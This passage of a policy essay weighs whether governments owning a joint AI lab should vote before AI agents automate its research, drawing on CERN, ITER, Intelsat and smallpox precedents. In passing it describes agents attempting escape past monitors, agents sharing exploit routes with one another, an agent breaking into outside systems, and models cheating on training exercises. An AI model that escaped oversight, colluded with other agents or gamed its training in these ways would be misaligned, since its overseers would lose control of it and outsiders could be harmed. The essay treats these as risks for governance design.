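Under Belfield's proposal, the partners would pay for one computing cluster and one frontier training run at a time. Their one recurring decision, every year or two, would be whether to fund the next cluster and run, much as CERN's members have paid for one accelerator after another. That would give them real leverage over a project that has to keep buying chips. But between funding decisions, management could run research agents for a year or more on machines the partners had already paid for.

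In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) advise "AI bridge powers", countries with serious AI talent and computing power but too little to compete alone. They recommend a structure that can decide quickly, with "member state oversight" and "operational autonomy for appointed leadership". They leave the details to the founders and don't list which decisions governments should keep for themselves.

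Abecassis and colleagues discuss automated research as a matter of competition. They warn that if the leading systems come to match the best human experts at AI research, countries that rely on open models or on copying others will fall further behind. A lab founded on this advice would have a strong reason to automate its research early and no written duty to ask its owners. The memo is short and meant to persuade governments that a joint lab is worth having, so one shouldn't read its lack of a list of decisions reserved for governments as a considered view that they should stay out of this one.

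In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The proposal is meant to prevent runaway AI, among other dangers, but it focuses on keeping outsiders from building such systems and leaves the detailed rules for later. The consortium's internal rules would matter more under a monopoly, because any intelligence explosion would then begin inside it.

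People have used the looser label "CERN for AI" for everything from a shared computing centre to a full frontier lab, and it doesn't specify who would approve automated research. Belfield cites 2024 reports that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years, explicitly inspired by CERN.

### A treaty that restricts the research itself

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty, led by the United States and China, that aims to halt the advance of AI before anyone builds systems that could automate AI research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

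The treaty would prohibit training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so a multinational frontier lab could not train a competitive new model under it. Better methods could still make models more capable below that limit. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would therefore also restrict research into training methods that would significantly raise general-purpose systems' capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop such systems. An office with representatives of every signatory would decide which of this research may proceed under monitoring and which is banned. An Executive Council, initially consisting of only the United States and China, could veto the office's decisions.

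These rules apply whether a person or an AI system does the work. They would cover the recipe agents described earlier and human researchers who made the same changes to the training recipe. Inspectors would not have to measure how independently an agent works, which is the hardest part of any rule on automated research. But the treaty would also cover much of a frontier lab's everyday work.

An earlier draft was even broader. *Article VIII*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that inspired the treaty, restricted research into any improvement to frontier training methods that would make AI more capable, or cheaper to develop, deploy or use. This could have included a change that only reduced a new model's running costs. The current wording, with "significantly" and "dramatically", allows small changes, and the office would have to judge which changes are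 small.

*Article II* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lists the methods that go into a frontier model, including its architecture, the selection and generation of training data, and the training algorithms. A lab's council could reuse such a list without accepting the ban. A founding agreement could use it to define which changes to the next model an AI system would need approval to make.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also acknowledges that software research is hard to detect from outside. Under Article IX of its draft treaty, inspectors could interview researchers who used to work in restricted fields, track where they work, and place auditors inside organisations that might break the rules.

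In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change key thresholds immediately, and the change would stand for up to thirty days before the governments had to approve it. This suits a fast-moving subject. In the other plans, governments either vote beforehand or don't intervene in management's decisions.

### What Intelsat, CERN and ITER leave to their members

Intelsat's members reserved more decisions for themselves than MacAskill proposes for AI. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements. COMSAT, a private company created by the US government for the purpose, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The United States held a majority of the votes, but fourteen important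 decisions also needed some votes from its allies. These included decisions on the satellites, the budget, contracts and launches. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat resembles a multinational AI lab fairly closely. One country had most of the technology, a company from that country ran the project, and the other members depended on a list of reserved decisions to have any influence. But the decisions on the list differ from those an AI lab would make. A satellite launch needs a budget, a contract and a date, so it would have come before Intelsat's members several times, and after launch the satellite did much the same job for years. A lab director can start research agents on existing machines without a new budget, contract or date, and the agents may be much more capable six months later.

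Forethought also points out that the United States needs its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because the Netherlands and Taiwan supply equipment and chips that it can't currently replace. The allies negotiated fourteen protected decisions from a weak position in 1964, so countries with that much leverage over the chip supply should be able to negotiate one more protected decision.

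Under CERN's 1953 founding convention, its Council sets the organisation's scientific, technical and administrative policy, approves its programmes, adopts the budget, appoints the director-general and admits new members. In December 1994 the Council approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the world's largest particle accelerator. A Research Board chaired by the director-general, rather than the Council, normally chooses the experiments that run on the machines, after scientific committees have reviewed them.

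Under CERN's rules, a lab's management would need the Council's approval to automate research if it presented the change as a new programme. If management instead presented it as a better method for an approved programme, it would look like a choice of experiment rather than a matter for the Council. The founders set firmer limits in CERN's convention, which bars work for military requirements and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. The Council can't change either rule by an ordinary vote.

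At ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, the French nuclear regulator makes the most important safety decisions, rather than the project's members. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States own the project. Their council appoints the director-general, approves budgets and the overall project plan, and decides on new members. But the agreement they signed in 2006 requires ITER to follow French law on nuclear safety and licensing, so the regulator can set hold points, which are stages at which ITER must stop until the regulator lets it continue.

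In January 2022 the regulator declined to release the hold point for welding together the first sections of the reactor vessel. It wanted better answers on several matters, including radiation protection. A national authority thus stopped a project owned by seven powers just before a step that would have been very hard to reverse.

The French case is the best precedent for making an international laboratory wait, but it would be hard to repeat for AI. The French regulator had decades of experience with reactors, detailed law to apply and a weld that anyone could see. No country has a comparable authority for AI models that a lab uses internally. The lab's other owners might also suspect the host country's regulator of being lenient because the lab brought jobs and prestige, or of using its power to gain influence over them.

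### The safety review of the Large Hadron Collider

Before starting the LHC, CERN had to address some critics' fear that collisions in the machine might produce microscopic black holes or other exotic objects that would grow and destroy the Earth. If the critics were right, a small group of scientists could harm people everywhere, most of whom had no vote at CERN. Automated AI research raises a similar concern.

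CERN had published a safety study in 2003, and its management then asked five physicists, four of them CERN staff, to update it. In their 2008 report, they argued mainly that cosmic rays have struck the Earth, the Sun and other bodies for billions of years, at energies above those of the LHC, without destroying them. The Scientific Policy Committee, a group of mostly outside scientists that advises the Council, reviewed and endorsed the report. The Council received the results in June 2008, and the first beam went around the ring that September.

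The delegates therefore had an independent opinion before the LHC started, which the owners of a multinational AI lab would not have under most of the plans above. But the delegates had approved the LHC in 1994, and the convention did not require another vote on whether it was safe to switch on. By 2008 the members had spent billions on it. A review at that stage can reassure a council, but a council would find it very hard to act on an unfavorable one. Critics sued in federal court in Hawaii, but the judge found that the court had no jurisdiction and did not rule on the physics.

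A safety review of automated AI research could follow the same path, from the lab's own staff to outside experts and then to the council. Its evidence would be much weaker, because collisions like the LHC's have happened many times in nature, and nobody has a similar record for thousands of AI systems that improve their successors. The risk from a collision also stays the same from year to year, so CERN could rely on its review for as long as it ran the machine at similar energies. An AI lab would have to repeat the review every time its agents changed the model.

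### Research on live smallpox virus

The arrangements for smallpox come closest to government approval of particular research. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and laboratories around the world then destroyed or handed over their samples of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The only authorised stocks are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at the Vector institute in Siberia. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, agreed in 1999 to keep these stocks for a few years of research and has put off destroying them ever since. In 2002 it asked that the research have a defined purpose and a time limit, and that WHO review it regularly.

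Scientists at the two laboratories must submit each proposed project with live virus to a WHO committee of experts before they start. The committee reports on the work, WHO teams inspect both sites, and the Assembly reconsiders whether to keep the virus at all. So governments decide whether this kind of research should happen and for what purpose, while experts decide on individual projects.

A multinational lab could divide the work in the same way. Its council would vote on whether AI systems may do research on their successors and for what purposes, and a standing committee would approve each programme. WHO's committee handles a small number of projects a year, but research agents could start thousands of experiments in a day. The lab's experts would therefore have to approve types of experiment rather than each one, with limits on what the agents may change.

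Governments can also control a virus more easily than an AI model. The authorised smallpox stocks are in two known places, and scientists need a high-security laboratory to work with them, whereas a lab can copy a model in minutes and run the copies on the machines it uses for other work. The Assembly's resolutions aren't legally binding, so the system depends on the United States and Russia choosing to comply. The member states of a multinational lab could do better, because a founding agreement would bind the management they employ.

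The smallpox rules have missed things even with so few places to watch. In 2014, staff at the US National Institutes of Health in Maryland found forgotten vials of variola from the 1950s in a storage room. A few years later, scientists at the University of Alberta built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA they had ordered from a company. The scientists didn't need WHO's approval because its rules cover variola, although the same method might well work for smallpox. A rule that reserved only "automated AI research" for the council could fail in the same way if management allowed a model to keep learning from its own work and called it maintenance.

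## Should member states have to approve?

If smallpox escaped from either of the two authorised laboratories, it could infect people in any country, so every WHO member has a reason to want a say in the research. The argument for a vote on automated AI research also starts from harm that could cross borders. It adds that some of the damage could be irreversible, that whoever holds the lab's unreleased models would gain power over the other members, and that management, which would otherwise decide, has its own reasons to say yes. Most of the writing behind these claims is about companies, and some of the claims apply better than others to a lab that governments own.

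### Harm that crosses borders

In an open letter on 14 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote, "No company should be able to decide by itself which risks the world must ..." (quoted in Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026). The same complaint applies to a multinational lab, even though it isn't a private company, if its director can start automated research as a routine scheduling decision, because one manager would then be choosing the risks for people in all the member states and beyond.

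IFP warns that automated research could bring forward dangers that would otherwise arrive much later and leave people with less oversight of the systems involved. Today's models can already design working viral genomes, and defenders need time to prepare against abilities like that. In IFP's most worrying scenario, such abilities would improve in large jumps every week or even every day. IFP admits that these risks are hard to evaluate on existing evidence, so this part of the argument is only as strong as the case that automation would greatly speed up progress. The Medicare breach is firmer evidence because it did not depend on any speed-up.

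The point supports a much wider vote than a council could hold. EFAI's seven countries have about 270 million inhabitants, roughly 3% of the world's population. Australians would have no more say in that lab than they had in OpenAI's test runs. A council vote is still better than a director's decision, because governments have to explain themselves to voters, and a government that owns part of the lab can't blame a foreign company for what happens.

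### Damage that nobody can undo

The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* reports that Türk also warned that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change". With today's systems, staff can normally reverse a decision to start a research programme by switching the agents off and going back to an older model. But they can't take back anything that has left the lab, such as a stolen copy of a model, a training method that an agent has posted online, or an attack on somebody else's computers. A council that learns of a programme after a month can still stop it, but it can't retrieve a model stolen in the meantime. This is the main reason to prefer a vote beforehand to a report afterwards.

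A rough calculation with invented figures shows how likely the damage has to be to justify a vote. Suppose a lab spends €1 billion a year, and waiting for a vote wastes six weeks of spending, or about €115 million. Suppose also that a bad programme would do €100 billion of damage. The vote is worth its cost if it prevents one such disaster in about 870 programmes. But the council won't recognise every bad programme. If it would stop only one in ten, more than about 1.2% of the programmes it votes on would have to be bad for the vote to be worthwhile.

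Waiting might cost less than estimated, since the rest of the lab would keep working, or more, if a rival pulled ahead or the research would have produced a valuable medicine. The damage could also be far more or less than €100 billion. In this calculation, the council's ability to recognise a bad programme matters as much as the size of the danger, because the vote prevents no damage if delegates approve every programme, however dangerous.

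### Power over the other members

A lab's internal models may be much better than anything outsiders can use. IFP expects automated research to widen that gap, which could give a company great economic power or a large advantage in cyber operations and persuasion, though it calls these risks speculative. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research skills to themselves, and six raised the concentration of power as a danger.

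Allies already bargain over access to models. In June 2026 the European AI Forum, an advocacy group, complained in *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) that a US government directive had blocked foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The group wants more European spending on AI, so it had reason to emphasize the directive. But within days the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

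Even a government that thought an accident impossible would have a reason to want a vote, because the country that hosts a multinational lab's machines or supplies most of its staff would be best placed to use an internal model first, or to keep it if the partnership broke down. MacAskill wants every founder of his project to have access to a kill switch because of this advantage. Automated research would make the problem worse, because the model inside the lab could be several improvements ahead of the one members last saw.

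The vote would protect a smaller member only if the largest one couldn't win it alone. It also wouldn't give anyone access to the model. A member that fears being shut out needs a right to use what the lab builds, and could ask for that whether or not the research is automated.

### Managers who want to say yes

A professor from China told Field and colleagues that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies will then try to remove the humans. IFP also worries that competition will push companies to spend on capabilities when they should be improving their monitoring. A non-profit lab has no share price, but its director would still want results before the next budget or the end of their term, and its best staff could leave for a company that let them use agents.

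This argument is weaker than it looks, because the governments want results too. The seven countries behind EFAI are funding the lab to catch up, and a research minister who has promised voters a European breakthrough won't want to vote to delay it. But a government also pays for hospitals, police and power grids, and has to deal with the damage if something goes wrong, while the director answers only to the council. So delegates have somewhat more reason for caution than management, though perhaps not much more in the year before an election.

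### Which reasons apply to ordinary tools?

Every lab uses AI tools, and a council can't vote on all of them. A useful comparison is the coding assistant at the invented lab described earlier, where engineers read its code before merging it.

| Reason for a vote | Coding assistant | Automated AI research | Long-running agent with internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm could reach every member's population | Hardly, since engineers check its code | Yes, through more capable models and lost oversight | Yes, as in the Medicare breach |
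| Nobody could undo some of the harm | Rarely | Yes, if a model or method gets out | Yes, once it has entered someone else's system |
| Holders of internal models gain power over other members | Somewhat, if members have nothing as good | Yes, and the gap may widen | Somewhat |
| Management wants to say yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Management's incentives are the same in all three cases, so they can't be used to decide which uses need a vote. If those incentives were enough to require approval, the council would also have to approve the lab's text editors. The risks of cross-border harm and irreversible damage do separate the coding assistant from the other two cases, and both depend on what the AI system may do without a person checking first. These risks also apply to highly autonomous agents that do no AI research, so a founding agreement based on them would cover the maintenance agent whenever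 it can reach the internet, even if nobody at the lab regards it as part of the research.

### Slow votes and fast rivals

One objection to requiring approval is that governments are slow. In his note for Forethought, MacAskill lists bureaucracy among the main disadvantages of an international project compared with an American one. He fears that bureaucracy could make the project fall behind its competitors, and that incompetent decisions could lead to an AI takeover.

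Management can avoid some of the delay by applying early. A large training run takes months, so the lab could prepare its application during the run and add the test results at the end. If the vote still held the agents back for six weeks, the lab's software would improve at the old pace during that time. If automation would have cut the software's doubling time from six months to two, the lab would lose about half a doubling. That is a significant loss, but it would happen only once for each programme.

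Slow votes would be much more dangerous if the council also had to approve stopping a programme. Staff who see an agent breaking into a hospital's computers can't wait for seven governments to vote. The founding agreement should require a council vote to start a programme but let management stop one at any time.

Rivals are a harder problem. AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Neither leading country seems ready to go first. President Trump and Republican politicians opposed a slowdown when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one in September. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's call as a tactic to preserve America's lead,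 Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ* reports.

How much the delay from a vote matters depends on the lab's position relative to its rivals. EFAI would start far behind the leading companies, so a six-week vote there would hardly change which lab automated its research first. MacAskill designed his project to have a lead, so it would have time to wait. A lab that was level with its rivals would lose the most by waiting, but even there management sometimes accepts a delay, as OpenAI did when it paused for 11 days in September.

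Requiring a vote would also still let governments that feared a rival approve the programme quickly. The greater danger is that they would always approve it out of fear, without examining the safeguards. IFP proposes developing technology that countries could use to verify one another's restraint, so that a cautious country would not have to rely on trust. Until that technology exists, a council at a leading lab would be voting under considerable pressure to approve.

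### Vague lines and unqualified ministers

Several researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues doubted that anyone could define the decision that would need approval. A forecaster at a non-profit explained that the more concrete a limit is, the less it has to do with the danger it is supposed to prevent. A rule about an exact benchmark score is easy to check, but a lab can pass or fail it without being any closer to an intelligence explosion. Nobody can measure "autonomous self-improvement", although a rule against it would be closer to the danger. Another participant, who worked at a frontier company, expected verifying compliance with such rules to be "a nightmare".

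Verification is easier for a council than for an outside regulator, because the members own the machines and employ the staff, so their inspectors could check what each AI system has permission to do. It is still hard to define what needs approval. A third participant thought the change was already happening gradually, with no day on which self-improvement would suddenly start working. If so, managers could take many small steps without ever reaching a point where they had to ask for approval.

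Some steps would certainly fall below any threshold for approval. But if there is no rule, a director who gives the agents a little more freedom each month is just doing the job. Once a vote is required, splitting a programme into small pieces to avoid it means hiding the programme from the owners, who can dismiss directors for that. Staff who noticed would also know that something was wrong and whom to tell.

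Ministers would be voting on something few of them understand. IFP says even the US government lacks the institutions to keep up with technical progress towards full automation, and it recommends at least 184 staff and $84 million a year for CAISI. Finland or Luxembourg could hardly build an equivalent just to inform one vote. But a multinational lab's members could share a technical office, which would have only one lab to examine.

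Expertise wouldn't settle the matter anyway, because the experts disagree. Of the 25 researchers, 20 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. A government doesn't need to know which researchers are right to decide how much risk its population should bear. It also knows things the lab doesn't, such as how well its hospitals and power companies would withstand a wave of automated attacks.

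The objection is still serious, because a council that doesn't understand an application will probably approve it. The public might then trust a programme that nobody outside the lab had properly examined. If the members won't pay for competent advisers, the vote could be worse than openly letting management decide.

### Blackmail and leaks

A member might also refuse its consent until it got something unrelated, such as a data centre on its territory or more posts for its nationals. The more urgent the programme, the more a member could demand for its vote. Under MacAskill's rules, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders, so no small founder could block one alone. Blocking one would take four founders, but the United States could do it alone because it would hold 52% of the votes.

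Whether one member can block the lab's research to extract concessions thus depends mostly on the voting rule. A member that pays for much of the lab can already threaten to withhold its money, so a vote on research would add to its existing bargaining power. The timing would be new. Budgets come up on fixed dates, but management would ask to start the agents just when the lab was most eager to begin, which is when a refusal gives a member the most leverage.

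Applying for approval could also spread the lab's secrets. MacAskill expects security to be harder with more governments involved. IFP points out that a lab's models and research advances will become more valuable to spies, rival companies and AI agents trying to improve themselves as research becomes automated. Seven delegations, each with advisers and an office at home, would give spies many more targets.

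But an application needn't contain the most valuable secrets, such as the training recipe. Delegates have to know which experiments the agents may start, what the agents can access, how staff monitor them and what has gone wrong before. IFP argues that sharing general technical measures would do little to change the balance between the United States and China, because the leading companies in both countries probably know them already. IFP would still protect some breakthroughs.

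Two kinds of information would remain sensitive. A description of the lab's safeguards and their weak points would help anyone who wanted to get past them, so delegates would have to read it in a secure room and leave it there. The application itself would show that the lab had a model good enough to run its research, and rivals might speed up their own work if the agenda leaked. The lab could avoid that risk only by telling governments nothing, so it comes with any form of government control.

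### Who else could decide

The objections matter only in comparison with the alternatives. A founding agreement could leave the decision to management, give it to an independent board of experts, set rules in advance that no one has to vote on later, or ban automated research.

| | Management alone | Independent safety board | Rules agreed in advance | Outright ban | Council vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
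| Answers to the people at risk | Only through the council, afterwards | Through those who appoint it | Through the governments that write the rules | Through the governments that impose it | Yes, in member states |
| Free of pressure for progress | No | Mostly | Yes, once in force | Yes, once in force | Partly |
| Time to decide | Days | Weeks | Almost none | None | Weeks to months |
| Technical knowledge | High | High | High at first, then out of date | Little needed | Depends on its advisers |
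| Vague cases | Management chooses | Judges each case | Handles them badly | Handles them badly unless it covers all research | Judges each case |
| One member can block | No | No | While drafting | While drafting, or when others want to lift it | Depends on the voting rule |
| Secrets leaving the lab | None | Few | Few | Few | Most |

Management can decide faster than member states, knows more about the research and can better keep it secret. But people outside the lab would bear much of the risk of the director's choice, and the council could dismiss the director only after the damage was done. Leaving the decision to management may be good enough for a programme whose effects stay inside the lab and are easy to reverse.

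An independent board would take the decision away from the people who want results, and it would leak less than a council. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes one for an American project. A board can judge whether the monitoring works, but it has no particular authority to decide whether a rival's six-month lead justifies accepting a remaining 1% chance of disaster, since that is a judgment about what risks a population should bear. IFP similarly argues that, in the wider economy, only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate moving resources away from automated research.

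Unlike the other options, rules agreed in advance would be negotiated before governments knew whose programme they would affect, so there would be less to gain from blackmail and less pressure from an impatient director. Campaigners also favour such rules. More than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, supported *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which seeks international limits to prevent unacceptable AI risks. One former employee of a frontier company described a red line to Field and colleagues as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

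The rules go out of date. A participant from a frontier company expected any capability limit chosen now to look "pretty silly" later, and another researcher said that a limit set too early hampers useful work and one set too late is useless. IFP partly accepts this. It wants CAISI to write "if-then" guidelines, under which a measured capability or level of risk would trigger a particular response, but it doesn't want anyone to follow them to the letter. It thinks they would be useful mainly for making government and industry plan for the aftermath of an explosive jump in capabilities. In a multinational lab, somebody would have to revise the rules, which would bring the question back to the council.

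A ban is simple and needs little technical knowledge. MIRI's treaty comes close to one, because it applies to all countries and restricts the research whoever does it. But if a ban covered only the multinational lab, companies would go on automating their research, and the member states' populations would face most of the same dangers. Their own lab would fall behind and might lose the ability to study those dangers from the inside. The populations would also give up any benefits of the banned research, which IFP says could include new cures and faster economic growth.

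If the council could lift the ban by a vote, the ban would work as an approval requirement, with automation prohibited until management persuaded the members to allow it. That is probably the best arrangement for a lab near the frontier. A board of experts would examine the safeguards, the council would then decide whether AI systems may run the research, and rules fixed in advance would determine which programmes need a vote. A lab far behind the frontier could manage with less oversight. If companies had been running similar agents for a year, the main remaining danger would be the lab's agents gaining access to systems outside the lab, and a board could assess that without convening the ministers. The argument for a vote would grow stronger as the lab caught up.

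### What public figures have asked for

The prominent statements of 2026 mostly concern what governments should do about companies. Hardly any deal with a joint lab, and few call for approval of internal research.

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, not for a stop or a pause. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, so people who run automated research at the companies want tools to restrain it. But The Decoder reports that signatories' comments on the letter's website show disagreement about who should use those tools. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would rather the labs designed such mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form they should take and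 hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a plan is better than panic. The letter's 1,200 or 1,300 signatures therefore can't be counted as support for a government veto.

On 12 September Amodei published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes outside evaluation of models, coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI expressed agreement. Under this plan governments would help set the pace, but nobody would need their permission.

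Türk went further. On 7 September he asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). In an open letter a week later, he welcomed the companies' own efforts but said they were not nearly enough. The letter also urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe, according to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). Of these positions, this comes closest to demanding that somebody other than management decide on automated research. The request does not specify who would declare the research safe or what they would have to show. Brakel is policy director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that wants binding controls on AI. FLI supports the request and also wants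 countries to invest in hardware that could verify a later agreement between the United States and China.

Nothing in the call that heads of state launched on 21 September would give states a vote on a lab's plans. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), says that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and proposes an institution where states could talk. The organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Stubb, Finland's president, personally favours a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but he left the form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN.

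Of the leaders of EFAI's seven founding countries, only those of Finland, Germany and the Netherlands signed the statement about human control of frontier models. The leaders of France, Italy, Luxembourg and Poland have not signed, even though the statement is mild. Leaders can have many reasons for not signing, and the statement is still open to others. Of the nine founding countries MacAskill proposes, the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands signed.

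IFP supports preparation but doesn't think that automation currently justifies slowing down. Under its version of pacing, progress could still be much faster than it is today. IFP also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on guidelines for automated research. It doesn't suggest a council, but those institutes could provide the advisers a council would need.

President Trump is the most powerful opponent of a slowdown. On 13 September he and other Republicans came out against one, which had become a major issue in the midterm election campaign, according to Insider.gr's *ΟΗΕ*. Opposing a slowdown doesn't mean opposing government approval, since a government can approve quickly. In a joint project along MacAskill's lines, however, Trump's view would matter more than all the others, because the United States could start the research agents alone unless the founders had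 listed automated research as a major decision.

### What AI researchers told their interviewers

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited to discuss limits on automated research. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Ten came through personal contacts or recommendations from earlier participants, and others had written papers or joined workshops on related subjects. The participants were unusually interested in self-improving AI, so the share who considered it an urgent risk is weak evidence of how the profession as a whole sees it.

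The participants disagreed about red lines, which the researchers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Even supporters thought they would be hard to put into practice. Some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. The researchers used an AI model, Claude, to sort the transcripts by position, and one author identified the themes alone, so a second reader might have divided the positions somewhat differently.

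Support for transparency is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, almost all participants favoured it, while in the results, five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. Both can be true, because a person may want reporting and fixed limits together. Five of 25 participants is weak evidence that researchers would rather have reporting than rules. The most common suggestions were mandatory reports on the automation of research, more visibility into internal use, and meaningful human oversight.

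None of the participants was choosing between a report and a vote by the lab's owners, which differs from both a fixed limit and disclosure alone. Those who disliked red lines mainly objected to their rigidity. One wanted "dynamic" governance, and another wanted rules that could adapt as capabilities change. A repeated vote could meet that objection better than a fixed threshold, provided that members properly reviewed the programme each time. The participant who preferred mandatory reporting wanted people to be able to "make informed decisions as things develop", which would require somebody to be entitled to make them.

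The interviews also hint at what delegates might think. Researchers at frontier companies said they regularly discussed recursive improvement and that their leaders encouraged it, while a doctoral student said that raising it in academic circles could get a person labelled a crackpot. Several participants described similar scepticism in Germany and Britain, and the professor from China said people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away. Field and colleagues call these national comparisons speculative, and the interviews predate the incidents of 2026. But if research ministries take advice from sceptical academics at home, some delegates would come to the first vote thinking they were being asked to approve an ordinary software project.

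## How would an approval work in practice?

A delegate who mistakes the application for an ordinary software project will probably approve it without much thought, so the approval procedure matters almost as much as the right to vote. No joint lab has run such a procedure. In the example below, the lab, its programme and every figure without a named source are fictional. The voting rules come from MacAskill's note for Forethought, because no other plan for a joint lab gives enough figures to count the votes. Most of the safeguards come from writing about companies, or about an American project with a single owner.

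The lab has the nine founders MacAskill proposes and a billion GPU-hours a year, equal to about 114,000 GPUs running continuously. In January it finishes training a model, and management proposes running 5,000 copies of it as agents to improve the training recipe for the next one. Like the recipe agents described earlier, each would pick a change, test it for an hour on two GPUs, and put it forward for the next model if it works. The agents would use about 88 million GPU-hours a year, or 9% of the lab's total. Management asks for up to 15% to leave room for larger tests later.

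### The trigger

The founding agreement requires a vote before any AI system may start experiments that no person chose. The rule applies when an engineer asks for a login that would let the agents submit their own jobs to the cluster. The security team can't issue that login without an approval number from the council, so it refuses, and management has to apply for approval.

An administrator could still bypass the check or issue the login under another name. The council's auditors therefore compare the list of agent logins with the list of approvals every month.

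Management expected all this and wrote most of its application while the model was still training. The council's rules allow four weeks for technical review and two weeks for governments to settle their positions.

### The safety case

The main document in the file is a safety case, the evidence-backed argument that the programme is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. The developer has to show why the system is safe enough, and reviewers don't have to prove that it is dangerous. For example, the US nuclear regulator expects reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years (Hastings-Woodhouse). Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI agents, so the council would have to choose one.

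A safety case starts with one broad claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Management's broad claim is that 5,000 agents can run for six months, in this facility and with these permissions, with very little risk of an escape, a theft or a hidden flaw in the next model.

The claim about escape depends on three others: agents rarely try to get out, a monitor catches nearly all attempts, and the facility's isolation stops most of the rest. If 5,000 agents each run one test an hour, they make 120,000 runs a day. If one run in 10,000 includes an escape attempt, there are 12 attempts a day, or about 2,200 in six months. Management states that its monitor catches 99% of them, which would leave 22. If the isolation stops 99% of those, the expected number of escapes is about 0.2, or roughly a one in five chance of at least one escape.

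The delegates may find that figure far too high, but they can see where it comes from and which part to improve. The multiplication also assumes the safeguards fail independently. But agents that share notes can tell one another which route works, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board in July, so all 5,000 could soon exploit a gap that one agent finds.

The closest thing to a template is *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during its 11-day pause in September 2026. It proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that anyone can yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability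 brings new complexity.

As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation would cover three parts of the work:

- training that discourages misbehaviour, for example by finding and repairing exercises that a model can win by cheating
- the isolated environments in which models run
- live monitoring

A colleague from outside the training team then writes a dissent report, identifying flaws in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Finally, the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run is also held accountable for the safety case in their performance review.

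The dissent report and the individual vetoes are good ideas for any lab. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model, so a multinational lab should treat this internal process as the stage before the council's. OpenAI also wrote the proposal for individual training runs, while the recipe agents would contribute to many runs. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* mentions that staff should be able to trace everything a misaligned model later contributed to, such as training data or grades. That would be useful here, so management's file includes a register of every change, exercise and grade an agent supplies to the next model.

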